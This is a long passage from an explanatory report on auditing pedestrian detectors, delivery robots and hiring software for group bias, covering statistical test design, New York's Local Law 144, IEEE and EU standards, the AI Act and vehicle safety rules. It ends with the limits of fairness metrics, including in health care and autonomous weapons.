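An audit that covers two sexes, four age bands, three bands of skin tone, two light levels and two levels of occlusion has 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, or cells. At 3,840 people per cell, it needs about 369,000 people. Filming on the street would take far more, because the auditors would have to keep filming until they had enough people in the rarest cell. If half-hidden, dark-skinned girls at night make up one in 1,000 of the people who pass, the auditors would have to film about 3.8 million people.

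Real audits fall far short of this. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits software that predicts patients' medical risks, has 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients. Its smallest combined group, Black patients without insurance, has 30. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a robot misses 40% of people after dark and the test includes three wheelchair users, it would miss all three by chance about 6% of the time.

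Testing many cells also produces false alarms. Sex, age and skin tone give 24 groups. Comparing one group with each of the other 23 under all four combinations of light and occlusion takes 92 tests. If the robot treats everyone alike, about five of those tests will still be significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which raises the number of people the auditors need per cell from 3,840 to about 9,000.

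It seems better to use the failure analysis to choose a few comparisons in advance, and to include enough people in each. Children at night and wheelchair users behind parked cars would be good candidates for the robot. The auditors can still look through the other cells, but should treat anything they find there as a lead to check on new data.

### When finding no gap means something

Suppose the auditors test 100 children and 100 adults, and the robot misses 14 children and 10 adults. The difference is not statistically significant, but reporting "no significant bias" would mislead readers, because the test is too small to show that the robot treats the two groups equally. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 5 points in the children's favour to 13 points against them.

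An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is larger than the tolerance. The robot passes only if the data rule that out. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely within the tolerance. With 4,000 people in each group and miss rates of 10.4% and 10%, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.5 points, so the robot passes if the tolerance is 2 points.

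Passing also requires a large sample. If both groups have a true miss rate of 10%, the audit needs about 3,850 people per group to give the robot an 80% chance of passing. If the true rate for children is 11% instead, it needs about 11,600 per group, even though the robot is still within the tolerance.

Singh and colleagues suggest the ordinary test for external auditors, who want to be able to declare a system unfair, and mention the reversed test for internal auditors who want to conclude that it is fair. A maker that collects too little data will usually find nothing wrong under the ordinary test but fail the reversed one. The maker of a machine that can run into people should therefore have to pass the reversed test before claiming equal performance. Auditors who have too little data for either verdict should report the result as inconclusive.

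### From a gap to a repair

If the robot misses 18% of wheelchair users and 10% of adults who walk unaided, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, the auditors next need to find out why. They can replay the missed encounters and check each step: whether the person appears in the camera image, whether the detector proposed a box, and whether a threshold then discarded it. They can also compare wheelchair users with walking people of the same apparent height. Direct access to the system makes these checks possible, and Raji and colleagues claim it as the main advantage of internal audits.

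If the detector proposes boxes for wheelchair users but scores those boxes just below the threshold, the engineers might lower the threshold or add training images. If a display board on the pavement hides seated people from a low camera, they could raise the camera or slow the robot down near such obstacles.

The retest needs to involve new people, because engineers who adjust the robot until it passes on the original recordings may only have fitted it to those recordings. The retest should also cover every group, not just wheelchair users.

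In the reflection stage, the company compares the results with the limits it chose at the start and decides whether to launch the product, delay it or abandon it. Raji and colleagues stress that an internal audit can lead a company to abandon a product, because the audit takes place before anyone has been hurt.

Monitoring continues after the launch. Raji and colleagues cite the makers of medical devices as a model, because they update a design history file as new risks appear and watch for problems in products already on sale. A robot changes with every software update, and its surroundings change when people put on winter coats or the company moves to another city, so someone has to film and count a new sample of pedestrians at intervals. A sample of 680 people per group would probably detect a rise in one group's miss rate from 10% to 15% if the other group's stayed at 10%, but not a rise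 to 12%.

### Who does the audit and who pays

| | Internal | Contracted | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Employees | A firm that the maker hires | Researchers, journalists or a regulator |
| Access | Model, data, logs and staff | Whatever the contract allows | Usually only the robot's behaviour, unless the law grants more |
| Pressure | Not to delay a launch | To be hired again | To find something worth publishing or enforcing |
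| Timing | Before launch | Before or after | Usually after |

Outside auditors are less exposed to a company's internal pressures, but Raji and colleagues note that they can typically see only a system's outputs, because companies protect training data and models as trade secrets. With a delivery robot, they may see even less. A researcher can send thousands of photographs to an online face-recognition service, but can test a delivery robot only by walking in front of it.

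Companies pay the contracted auditors who examine them, which gives the auditors an incentive to report favorable results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring audits, cites research on air pollution that found false data from both companies and third-party auditors. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests. Internal audits can also help, because they produce documents that outsiders can check.

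### New York's mandatory audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for hiring and promotion. Employers that use this software must have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law does not require testing for bias by age or disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

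The central number is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. When software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

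US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to meet it. The rule also does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for a measured ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09.

The rule would be dangerous if applied to robots. A robot that detects 95% of adults would pass if it detected only 76% of children, a ratio of 0.8. It would then miss 24% of children, nearly five times the rate for adults.

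### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched employers' websites for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. Among 391 employers they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. This does not show that the rest broke the law, because the duties apply only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the software meets any of these conditions, and two companies can use the same software and have different duties. The study's title refers to the resulting problem that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the rule or is not covered by it.

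A rule for robots could fail in the same way if it applied only to machines that act without human supervision, because a company could hire one remote operator for every 50 robots and claim to be exempt. Defining the rule's scope by what the machine does, such as moving among pedestrians, would be safer.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A bad result could invite a lawsuit, so these clients may have thought it cheaper to withhold the audit than to publish it as the law requires. The published figures are probably favourable in large part because bad results were withheld.

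Gerchick and colleagues later assembled 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. They also found flaws that no single ratio would reveal. Some auditors had tested software on invented applicants with randomly generated scores. The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer could publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor graded tools against its standards, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the law does not specify how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it.

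In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Suppose software selects 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, while another 50 applicants have no recorded group. If all 50 belonged to this group, its selection rate could range from 27% (40 of 150) if none of them were selected to 60% (90 of 150) if all were. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

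When nobody could judge some people's ages, a robot's auditors can still calculate a range for how often it fails to detect children. If the robot misses 20 of 200 known children and 30 of 100 people of unknown age, its true miss rate for children could be as low as 7% or as high as 22%. The low figure assumes that the people of unknown age it missed were all adults and the ones it detected were all children, and the high figure assumes the reverse.

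### What the state found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced New York City's AI hiring law in the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

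Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, their publication and the independence of the auditors. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

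According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Hiring audits may therefore be examined more closely than they were before 2026.

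Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their use of such software but not to audit it. Courts there may still consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but has postponed the detailed rules on telling employees about it, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

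Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public register of audits that keeps old audits available and identifies the software version tested. They found employers replacing last year's audit with this year's at the same web address. Identifying the version matters even more for robots, because an update can change the detector overnight, and the published audit would then no longer describe the software in use.

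Relying on complaints would work even less well for pavement robots than it has in hiring, because a rejected applicant at least knows about the rejection, while a pedestrian whom a robot failed to detect may notice nothing unless it hits them. But a city's inspectors could test a robot without seeing its code, by sending a child-sized dummy or a volunteer in a wheelchair across its path at dusk, with someone ready to stop the robot. Thirty runs would reveal a failure as complete as the one IIHS found with reflective strips, but not a gap of 2 percentage points.

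## What standards and laws require

A delivery robot that misses wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians may be legal. Standards on algorithmic bias mostly describe how a maker can look for and record such a gap. The EU's AI Act imposes duties to deal with bias, but these apply to cars, drones and most robots only through other laws, some of which the EU may not finish until 2028.

### The bias profile in IEEE 7003

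Anyone can download IEEE 7003 for free, so a customer or campaigner can check a maker's work against it. Its full name is IEEE 7003-2024 because IEEE's board approved it in December 2024, although it came out the following month.

The standard centres on the bias profile, a record that the maker starts early and updates while the system is in use. The working group's summary, published by IEEE, covers both intended and harmful bias. A delivery robot's profile would therefore include a decision to give children extra room, the reasons for it, and any finding that the robot detects children late.

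The maker has to work out whom the system affects. For a delivery robot, that includes people who never ordered anything, such as a blind pedestrian on the same pavement. The maker then checks how well the data represent these people and assesses what could go wrong for them. It evaluates the robot before launch and again afterwards, because streets and software change.

The standard also gives criteria for choosing validation data (the examples used to check a model) and guidelines for setting the boundaries within which the developer has shown that the model works. A robot validated on dry pavements in daylight would need new tests before operating in snow or after dark, and its buyers would need to know that.

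Another part covers people misreading a system's output, for example by mistaking correlation for causation. If a robot's log shows few wheelchair users on a street, a city planner might conclude that the street does not need dropped kerbs. But the robot may have missed some wheelchair users, and the high kerbs may have kept others away.

IEEE 7003 sets no limit on how much error rates can differ between groups. A maker could find that its robot fails to detect 20% of wheelchair users and 10% of other adults, record in its bias profile why it considers this tolerable, and still have followed the standard's process. The profile would at least show a regulator or court that the maker knew about the difference.

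IEEE 7003 does not cover certification, although IEEE calls its processes "certification-oriented". A company's claim to follow the standard therefore does not mean that anyone outside the company has checked. IEEE (2022) published criteria on algorithmic bias for its separate certification programme, CertifAIEd. Volunteers from law, computer science, auditing and other fields developed the criteria in 16 workshops.

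### Reference works from ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC's technical report on bias, TR 24027, is more like a handbook. A maker can use it to look for problems and choose metrics, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. Smith (2023) counts 23 types of bias defined in it in *Operationalising AI bias standards*. ISO/IEC places acceptance criteria in inception, the first stage of a system's life, along with identifying stakeholders and choosing data sources. A maker who follows that order decides what is acceptable before designing anything.

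TS 12791 is about reducing bias once a maker has found it. The European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, came out in November 2024. Classification means choosing a category, and regression means estimating a number. A pedestrian detector does both, because it decides whether an object is a person and estimates the edges of the box around it. The document fits a planner less well, since a planner chooses what the car should do.

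*Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies in the AI Act, stresses that TS 12791 is a technical specification, not a standard. A maker that follows it is not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

### The draft European standard

The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, could create that presumption, but only after it becomes a harmonised standard, which happens when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The bias standard only opened for public comment that month, so its text may still change.

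According to Napolitano's commentary, the draft requires a maker to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, colour, disability and age. The maker must choose and justify a metric for each risk because, as the draft notes, no system can do best on every metric at once. The maker must also set its error tolerances before testing. All of this goes into a bias profile in the system's technical documentation.

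The draft requires the maker to show through testing that the system is acceptable. An equivalence test is one way to do that.

The Charter is a reasonable place to start, but it was not written for roads. Nothing in its list would prompt a carmaker to test its braking systems on people in reflective clothing, although the IIHS tests showed that some systems perform badly in that case.

The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes, which is a bigger problem for cars. A pedestrian detector's output is a box around a person, and the outcome is whether the car stops. If the detector eventually found everyone but found wheelchair users a second later than other adults, a test that only counted detections would show no gap. In that extra second, a car travelling at 30 mph would get about 13 metres closer to them.

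The draft's scope also gives makers some room. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the entry for the draft from the German standards institute DIN, describes it as covering, among other things, any bias that a system's provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification. Pedestrians are neither providers nor deployers. The entry places this "in the context of the AI Act", which is concerned with biases that endanger health and safety, so a carmaker could hardly declare that it wants a dangerous bias. It might more easily do so for a less harmful one, such as a bias that makes some people wait longer at crossings.

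Napolitano mainly objects that the people affected will not see any of these choices. Only the maker and the authorities see the bias profile, whereas even New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of their audits. Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make that process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

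### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the Act's main duties on biased data and applies to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as hiring or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product.

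Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system, so footage from Pittsburgh alone would be weak training data for a car sold in Naples.

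The requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" does not specify how many images of wheelchair users a developer needs. A developer might meet it by matching wheelchair users' share of the people on the street, but the duty to correct dangerous biases is a good reason to collect more.

Article 9 also requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand, and the Act does not supply the thresholds. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate.

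The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market before those dates need to comply only if their design changes significantly. A maker can also keep selling new units of an unchanged model. Whether retraining a detector counts as a significant change could matter a great deal for machines that get new software every few weeks.

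The amendment also clarifies that AI a company uses solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pedestrian detector is clearly a safety component, but software that sends empty robotaxis to the districts with the most demand probably isn't. Article 6(1) would therefore not make that software high-risk, even if it served poorer districts badly.

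### The separate route for cars, drones and machinery

Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, even though the detector can be high-risk. Annex I of the Act divides EU product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in products under Section A, such as medical devices, but not to those in products under Section B, which includes cars, trains, marine equipment and unmanned aircraft.

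For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) now applies only these provisions:

- Article 6(1), which classifies a system as high-risk.
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws.
- Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), but only in so far as the sector's own law has taken in the Act's requirements.

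Classification as high-risk therefore places almost no direct duties on a carmaker. The amendments to other laws instead require the Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under vehicle or aviation law.

Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the European Union moved it to Section B to avoid overlaps with its Machinery Regulation. This affects industrial robot arms and probably most delivery robots. The Commission has firmer instructions for machinery, and must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on data, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

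| Machine | Law that would contain the duties on bias | What the Commission must do with Article 10 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Vehicle approval law | Take it into account | None |
| Drone | Aviation law | Take it into account | None |
| Delivery robot sold as machinery | Machinery Regulation | Reflect its relevant requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Care robot sold as a medical device | AI Act | Nothing, as it applies directly | 2 August 2028 |

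The difference in wording could matter. The Commission could take Article 10 into account and still decide that existing vehicle tests are enough. It would be harder to argue that machinery rules "reflect" Article 10 if they did not mention bias.

It is less clear whether the machinery rules will cover bias that injures nobody. A robot that blocks the only dropped kerb disadvantages wheelchair users, but the Commission's power under these rules is to add health and safety requirements. The Commission must also keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights too, so its power could be read more broadly.

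The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, may still matter for robots. Until the EU has harmonised AI standards for machinery, a robot maker can follow the standards cited under the AI Act, and its robot is then presumed to meet the machinery requirements those standards cover. If the Commission cites prEN 18283, robot makers could use it this way.

Article 60a could also be useful before the sector rules are ready, because it lets member states allow makers of Section B products to test them in real conditions and check them against Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. A carmaker could then find out on public roads whether its car would meet Article 10, even though no law yet requires the car to do so.

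The Article 2(2) list also omits Article 77, which lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that suspected a car was failing to detect dark-skinned pedestrians would therefore probably need a power under another law to see the manufacturer's test results.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

To compare miss rates between groups, a maker has to know each person's group. EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Age and sex are not among them, so comparing children with adults raises fewer difficulties. But a label such as "wheelchair user" may reveal health information, and a label for skin tone arguably reveals something about ethnic origin.

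Article 4a, which the European Union added to its AI Act in July 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces a similar permission in Article 10 and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI, but does not require these newly covered groups to look for bias.

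Under these strict conditions, the maker must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise and secure the data, control who can see them, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A later retest may then need new people, which is good practice anyway.

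No other party may receive or access the data, which could complicate outside audits. If a contracted auditor counts as another party, the maker would have to run the sensitive part of the test itself and give the auditor only the totals.

Article 4a is also missing from the Article 2(2) list. The amendment is only a few months old, and how the omission affects vehicle and robot makers is open to interpretation. On the plainest reading, a carmaker cannot rely on Article 4a to test a high-risk pedestrian detector. It would have to find a ground in general data protection law, such as explicit consent. A carmaker can get consent from volunteers on a staged course, but hardly from everyone its cars film on the street.

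That would be strange, because the maker of a harmless photo app could use sensitive data to check for bias that endangers people or leads to discrimination, but a carmaker could not use the same permission to check whether its cars hit some people more often than others.

A carmaker could argue that its detection model falls under the "other AI systems and models" in Article 4a until someone installs it in a vehicle. The regulation's preamble slightly supports this argument by describing bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. But the argument is weak for a model the carmaker developed only for its cars, and it does not cover tests of the finished vehicle.

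Robot makers may have a better route to permission to use sensitive data. The new machinery requirements must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 10, which now refers to Article 4a, so the Commission might include a permission like the one in Article 4a. However, Article 10 refers to Article 4a as a source of quality criteria for data, so the Commission could copy the safeguards without the permission. It is also doubtful whether a power to add health and safety requirements extends to permitting the use of sensitive data. An express provision in the machinery and vehicle laws would serve makers better than any of these arguments.

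### What vehicle safety rules ask for

Vehicle safety law rarely mentions bias, but some of its rules limit unequal risk. Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, if a crash is unavoidable and every option endangers someone's life, the vehicle must not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics. This rule covers bias in the vehicle's decisions, but it does not help a person the vehicle has failed to detect.

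UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, deals with detection indirectly by requiring the car to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. Read literally, this protects a child as much as an adult. Whether an approval test would reveal a difference in how the car responds to them depends on which test pedestrians are used. The UN forum that writes these rules has also drawn up a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies on a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

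Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The vehicles could meet the second aim while making one group less safe. In an invented example, human drivers in a city injure 80 adult and 20 child pedestrians each year, and automated cars would injure 40 adults and 30 children. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 70, but injuries to children would rise by half.

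The first aim protects children more, since a careful driver slows down near them. But a maker could claim to meet it by comparing totals, unless the principles require a comparison for each group. The Equality Act 2010 separately requires ministers to consider equality when they make policy, which gives them a reason to require group comparisons.

Makers can also follow voluntary safety standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the datasets used to develop it. Under this approach, a shortage of wheelchair users in the training data matters if it makes the car unsafe, whether or not it is considered discrimination. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass or fail limits for performance.

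The US rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued in 2024, requires new cars to stop without touching an adult or child dummy in specified situations. The child dummy runs out from between parked cars and is tested only in daylight, whereas the adult dummy is also tested in the dark. The detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* missed children far more often at night, so the rule does not require a child test in the condition where children probably face the greater risk.

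Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, also uses adult and child dummies, and in one test the child dummy emerges from behind parked cars. The results count toward a star rating. A car that hits the child dummy loses points but can still go on sale.

The child dummy in these tests is about the size of a six- or seven-year-old, and the adult dummy is about the size of an average man. The US rule has no dummy for a toddler or a wheelchair user. The tests also involve too few runs to measure a miss rate. If a car stops in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 14%.

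### Fixed limits or the developer's own

Apart from the dummy tests, nearly all of these documents let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. CEN/CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

A single maximum miss rate for pavement robots and cars would be too strict for the robots or too lenient for the cars. A pavement robot at walking pace can stop within a few metres, so it can safely detect people much later than a car at 60 mph can.

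A limit also means little unless the rule specifies the test. Khoshkdahan and colleagues changed one detector's miss rate about tenfold by adjusting only the confidence threshold. If a law capped the miss rate at 10% but let the maker choose the threshold, the images and the distances, almost any detector could pass.

Makers need more testing to prove that they meet a tighter limit. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1%, a maker needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A maker may be able to arrange that many encounters with adults, but would struggle to do so with wheelchair users at night. Legal limits are also slow to change, and one that is demanding today could be lax in five years.

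Developers who set their own tolerance gain from a generous one, while pedestrians bear the risk. Fixing the tolerance before testing stops developers from adjusting it to the results, but they can still start with a lenient one. A developer that expects a 9-point gap can set a tolerance of 10 points, find reasons for it and pass its own test. An authority that disagrees must then argue that the reasons were inadequate, which is harder than showing that a car exceeded a legal maximum.

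Letting developers set their own limits also makes products hard to compare. If one company allows a 2-point gap in miss rates and another limits the ratio of detection rates, a city choosing between their robots learns little from knowing that both passed. Napolitano adds that makers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so no outsider has to look at the limit before the system goes into use.

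Leaving the decision to standards bodies would not remove the problem. *Standardised bias?* questions whether relying on them is feasible or legitimate where fundamental rights are at stake. Deciding how much more risk a child may face than an adult is a political matter as well as a technical one, and people outside the industry should have a say.

The arguments against fixed limits are strongest for general rules that cover every kind of AI. They are much weaker for a narrow function such as braking for a pedestrian, because a regulator can specify the speed, the lighting and the test dummy along with the limit. It makes sense for regulators to set limits for the most dangerous situations and let developers justify their own tolerances elsewhere, provided they publish them.

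Standards should set a maximum failure rate that applies to every group. A limit on the gap between groups can be met by making detection worse for the better-served group, and a ratio like the four-fifths rule is far too lenient for detection. The US braking rule already takes this form, since it allows no contact with the adult or the child dummy. A short amendment could require the child test to be run in the dark as well, though some cars now on sale might fail it.

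## What fairness metrics leave out

A regulator that caps the miss rate for every group still has to judge what a given rate means for the people a machine passes. Even when the measurements are accurate, a gap in detection may not mean a gap in harm, a system with equal errors may still be unfair, a machine with a smaller gap between groups may be less safe overall, and a good result may not last.

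### From missed frames to injured people

Suppose a detector misses adults in 10% of camera frames and children in 20%, so children seem to be in twice as much danger. If the misses are independent, a child is 32 times (2⁵) as likely as an adult to be missed in all of five frames, though both risks are then very small.

But a detector may never find some people, however many frames it has. The table keeps the rates of 10% and 20% per frame but varies how many of the missed frames show people the detector never finds:

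| Missed frames showing people the detector never finds | Adults missed in all five frames | Children missed in all five frames | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 0.032% | 32 |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.23% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| All | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |

A per-frame miss rate barely reflects the people a detector cannot detect. Even when they account for only one missed frame in a hundred, they make up most of the people the car misses in every frame. The gap between groups can also reverse. If the detector cannot detect 2% of adults and 1% of children, the car is about twice as likely to miss an adult in every frame, even though it misses children in twice as many frames overall.

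How badly a collision hurts someone depends on the speed and on the person's body. The table below uses the injury formula from *HABIT*, the simulated-driving benchmark. The formula ignores age, so the 65% for older people is a guess, and the miss rates are invented. The table covers 10,000 cases per group in which someone steps in front of a car that hits everyone it fails to detect in time:

| | Younger adults | Children | Older people |
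|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected in time | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Impact speed (metres per second) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of serious injury if hit | 43% | 15% | 65% |
| Serious injuries | 43 | 30 | 65 |

Children have the highest miss rate but the fewest serious injuries, because this car encounters them on slow streets. Older people have the same miss rate as younger adults but 50% more injuries. The order could change again if some groups step out more often than others. If children step out three times as often as younger adults, 90 children will be seriously injured for every 43 younger adults.

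Testing detection first makes sense because a car cannot brake for someone it has not detected, and waiting for injury figures would mean testing cars on pedestrians. The same reasoning supports counting the people a car fails to detect in time to stop, since that number is a much closer measure of harm than the number of frames in which the car missed someone.

### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

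Many US health systems use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found that in one widely used program, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they were, and less was spent on Black patients who were equally ill because they had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

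Equal error rates would not have revealed the problem. One patient might cost $10,000 a year to treat while another, who is equally ill but struggles to get appointments, costs $6,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly satisfies both equalised odds and calibration, which the impossibility theorems allow when prediction is perfect. But if help goes only to patients with predicted costs above $8,000, the second patient gets none.

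*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces many such harms to a mismatch between what people want to measure and what they do measure. Nobody can observe medical need directly, so designers substitute something they can count, and they should state and test the assumptions behind that substitution. COMPAS, the US program that scores defendants, has the same weakness because it treats a new arrest within two years as reoffending. That measure includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest.

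Jacobs and Wallach borrow their tests, reliability and validity, from the social sciences. Reliability means getting similar results when the thing being measured has not changed. Their example is an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Validity covers whether a measure captures what it is supposed to and what happens when people use it. A builder who sets the height of a kitchen counter by someone's standing height may have measured that person correctly, but the counter will be useless if they use a wheelchair.

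Agreement between two measures can also mislead. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of any other program that relies on arrests, because both would share the flaw in the arrest data. Two pedestrian detectors could likewise agree if both were trained on labels that left out the same people.

Software that predicts who will step off a kerb may be trained on a target as flawed as health-care cost. If no driver stops, a person waiting to cross stays on the kerb, and an annotator recording what happened will label them as not crossing. Kahn's experiment in Portland found that drivers passed Black men more often than other pedestrians at a marked crossing. A program that matched such labels equally well for everyone would partly be predicting whom drivers stop for, and a car that relied on it would stop for the same people.

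Measurement can still expose this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, a measure separate from the program's target. An auditor of the kerb software could similarly ask a sample of pedestrians whether they had wanted to cross. But someone has to suspect the target before they will pay for a second measure, and equal error rates give them little reason for suspicion.

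### Equal accuracy in a weapon

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves, are the hardest case for the idea that equal errors make a system fair. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes two ways bias can lead to civilian deaths. First, a system can mistake civilians for threats. It might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them, or classify a group of armed men as a target when they are hunting or celebrating. Second, a system can miss civilians altogether, for example because its training data contained few wheelchair users, so that an attacker underestimates how many people are near a target.

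Equal accuracy across groups is useful when a system estimates which civilians are near a target. A system that finds 95% of walking adults but only 60% of wheelchair users would give a commander a systematically wrong estimate. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, and Bruun and Bo argue that this duty covers the whole civilian population in its diversity. Reducing bias may therefore be a legal duty.

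Equal accuracy settles much less about choosing targets. Suppose a system flags 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians, whatever group they belong to. Two districts each have 10,000 civilians, but one has 100 fighters and the other has 10 (the numbers are invented):

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Civilians flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 47% | 8% |

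The system is fair by the standard of equalised odds, yet most of the people it flags in the first district, and more than nine in ten in the second, are civilians. Error rates also cannot show whether an attack meets the requirements of humanitarian law, such as whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

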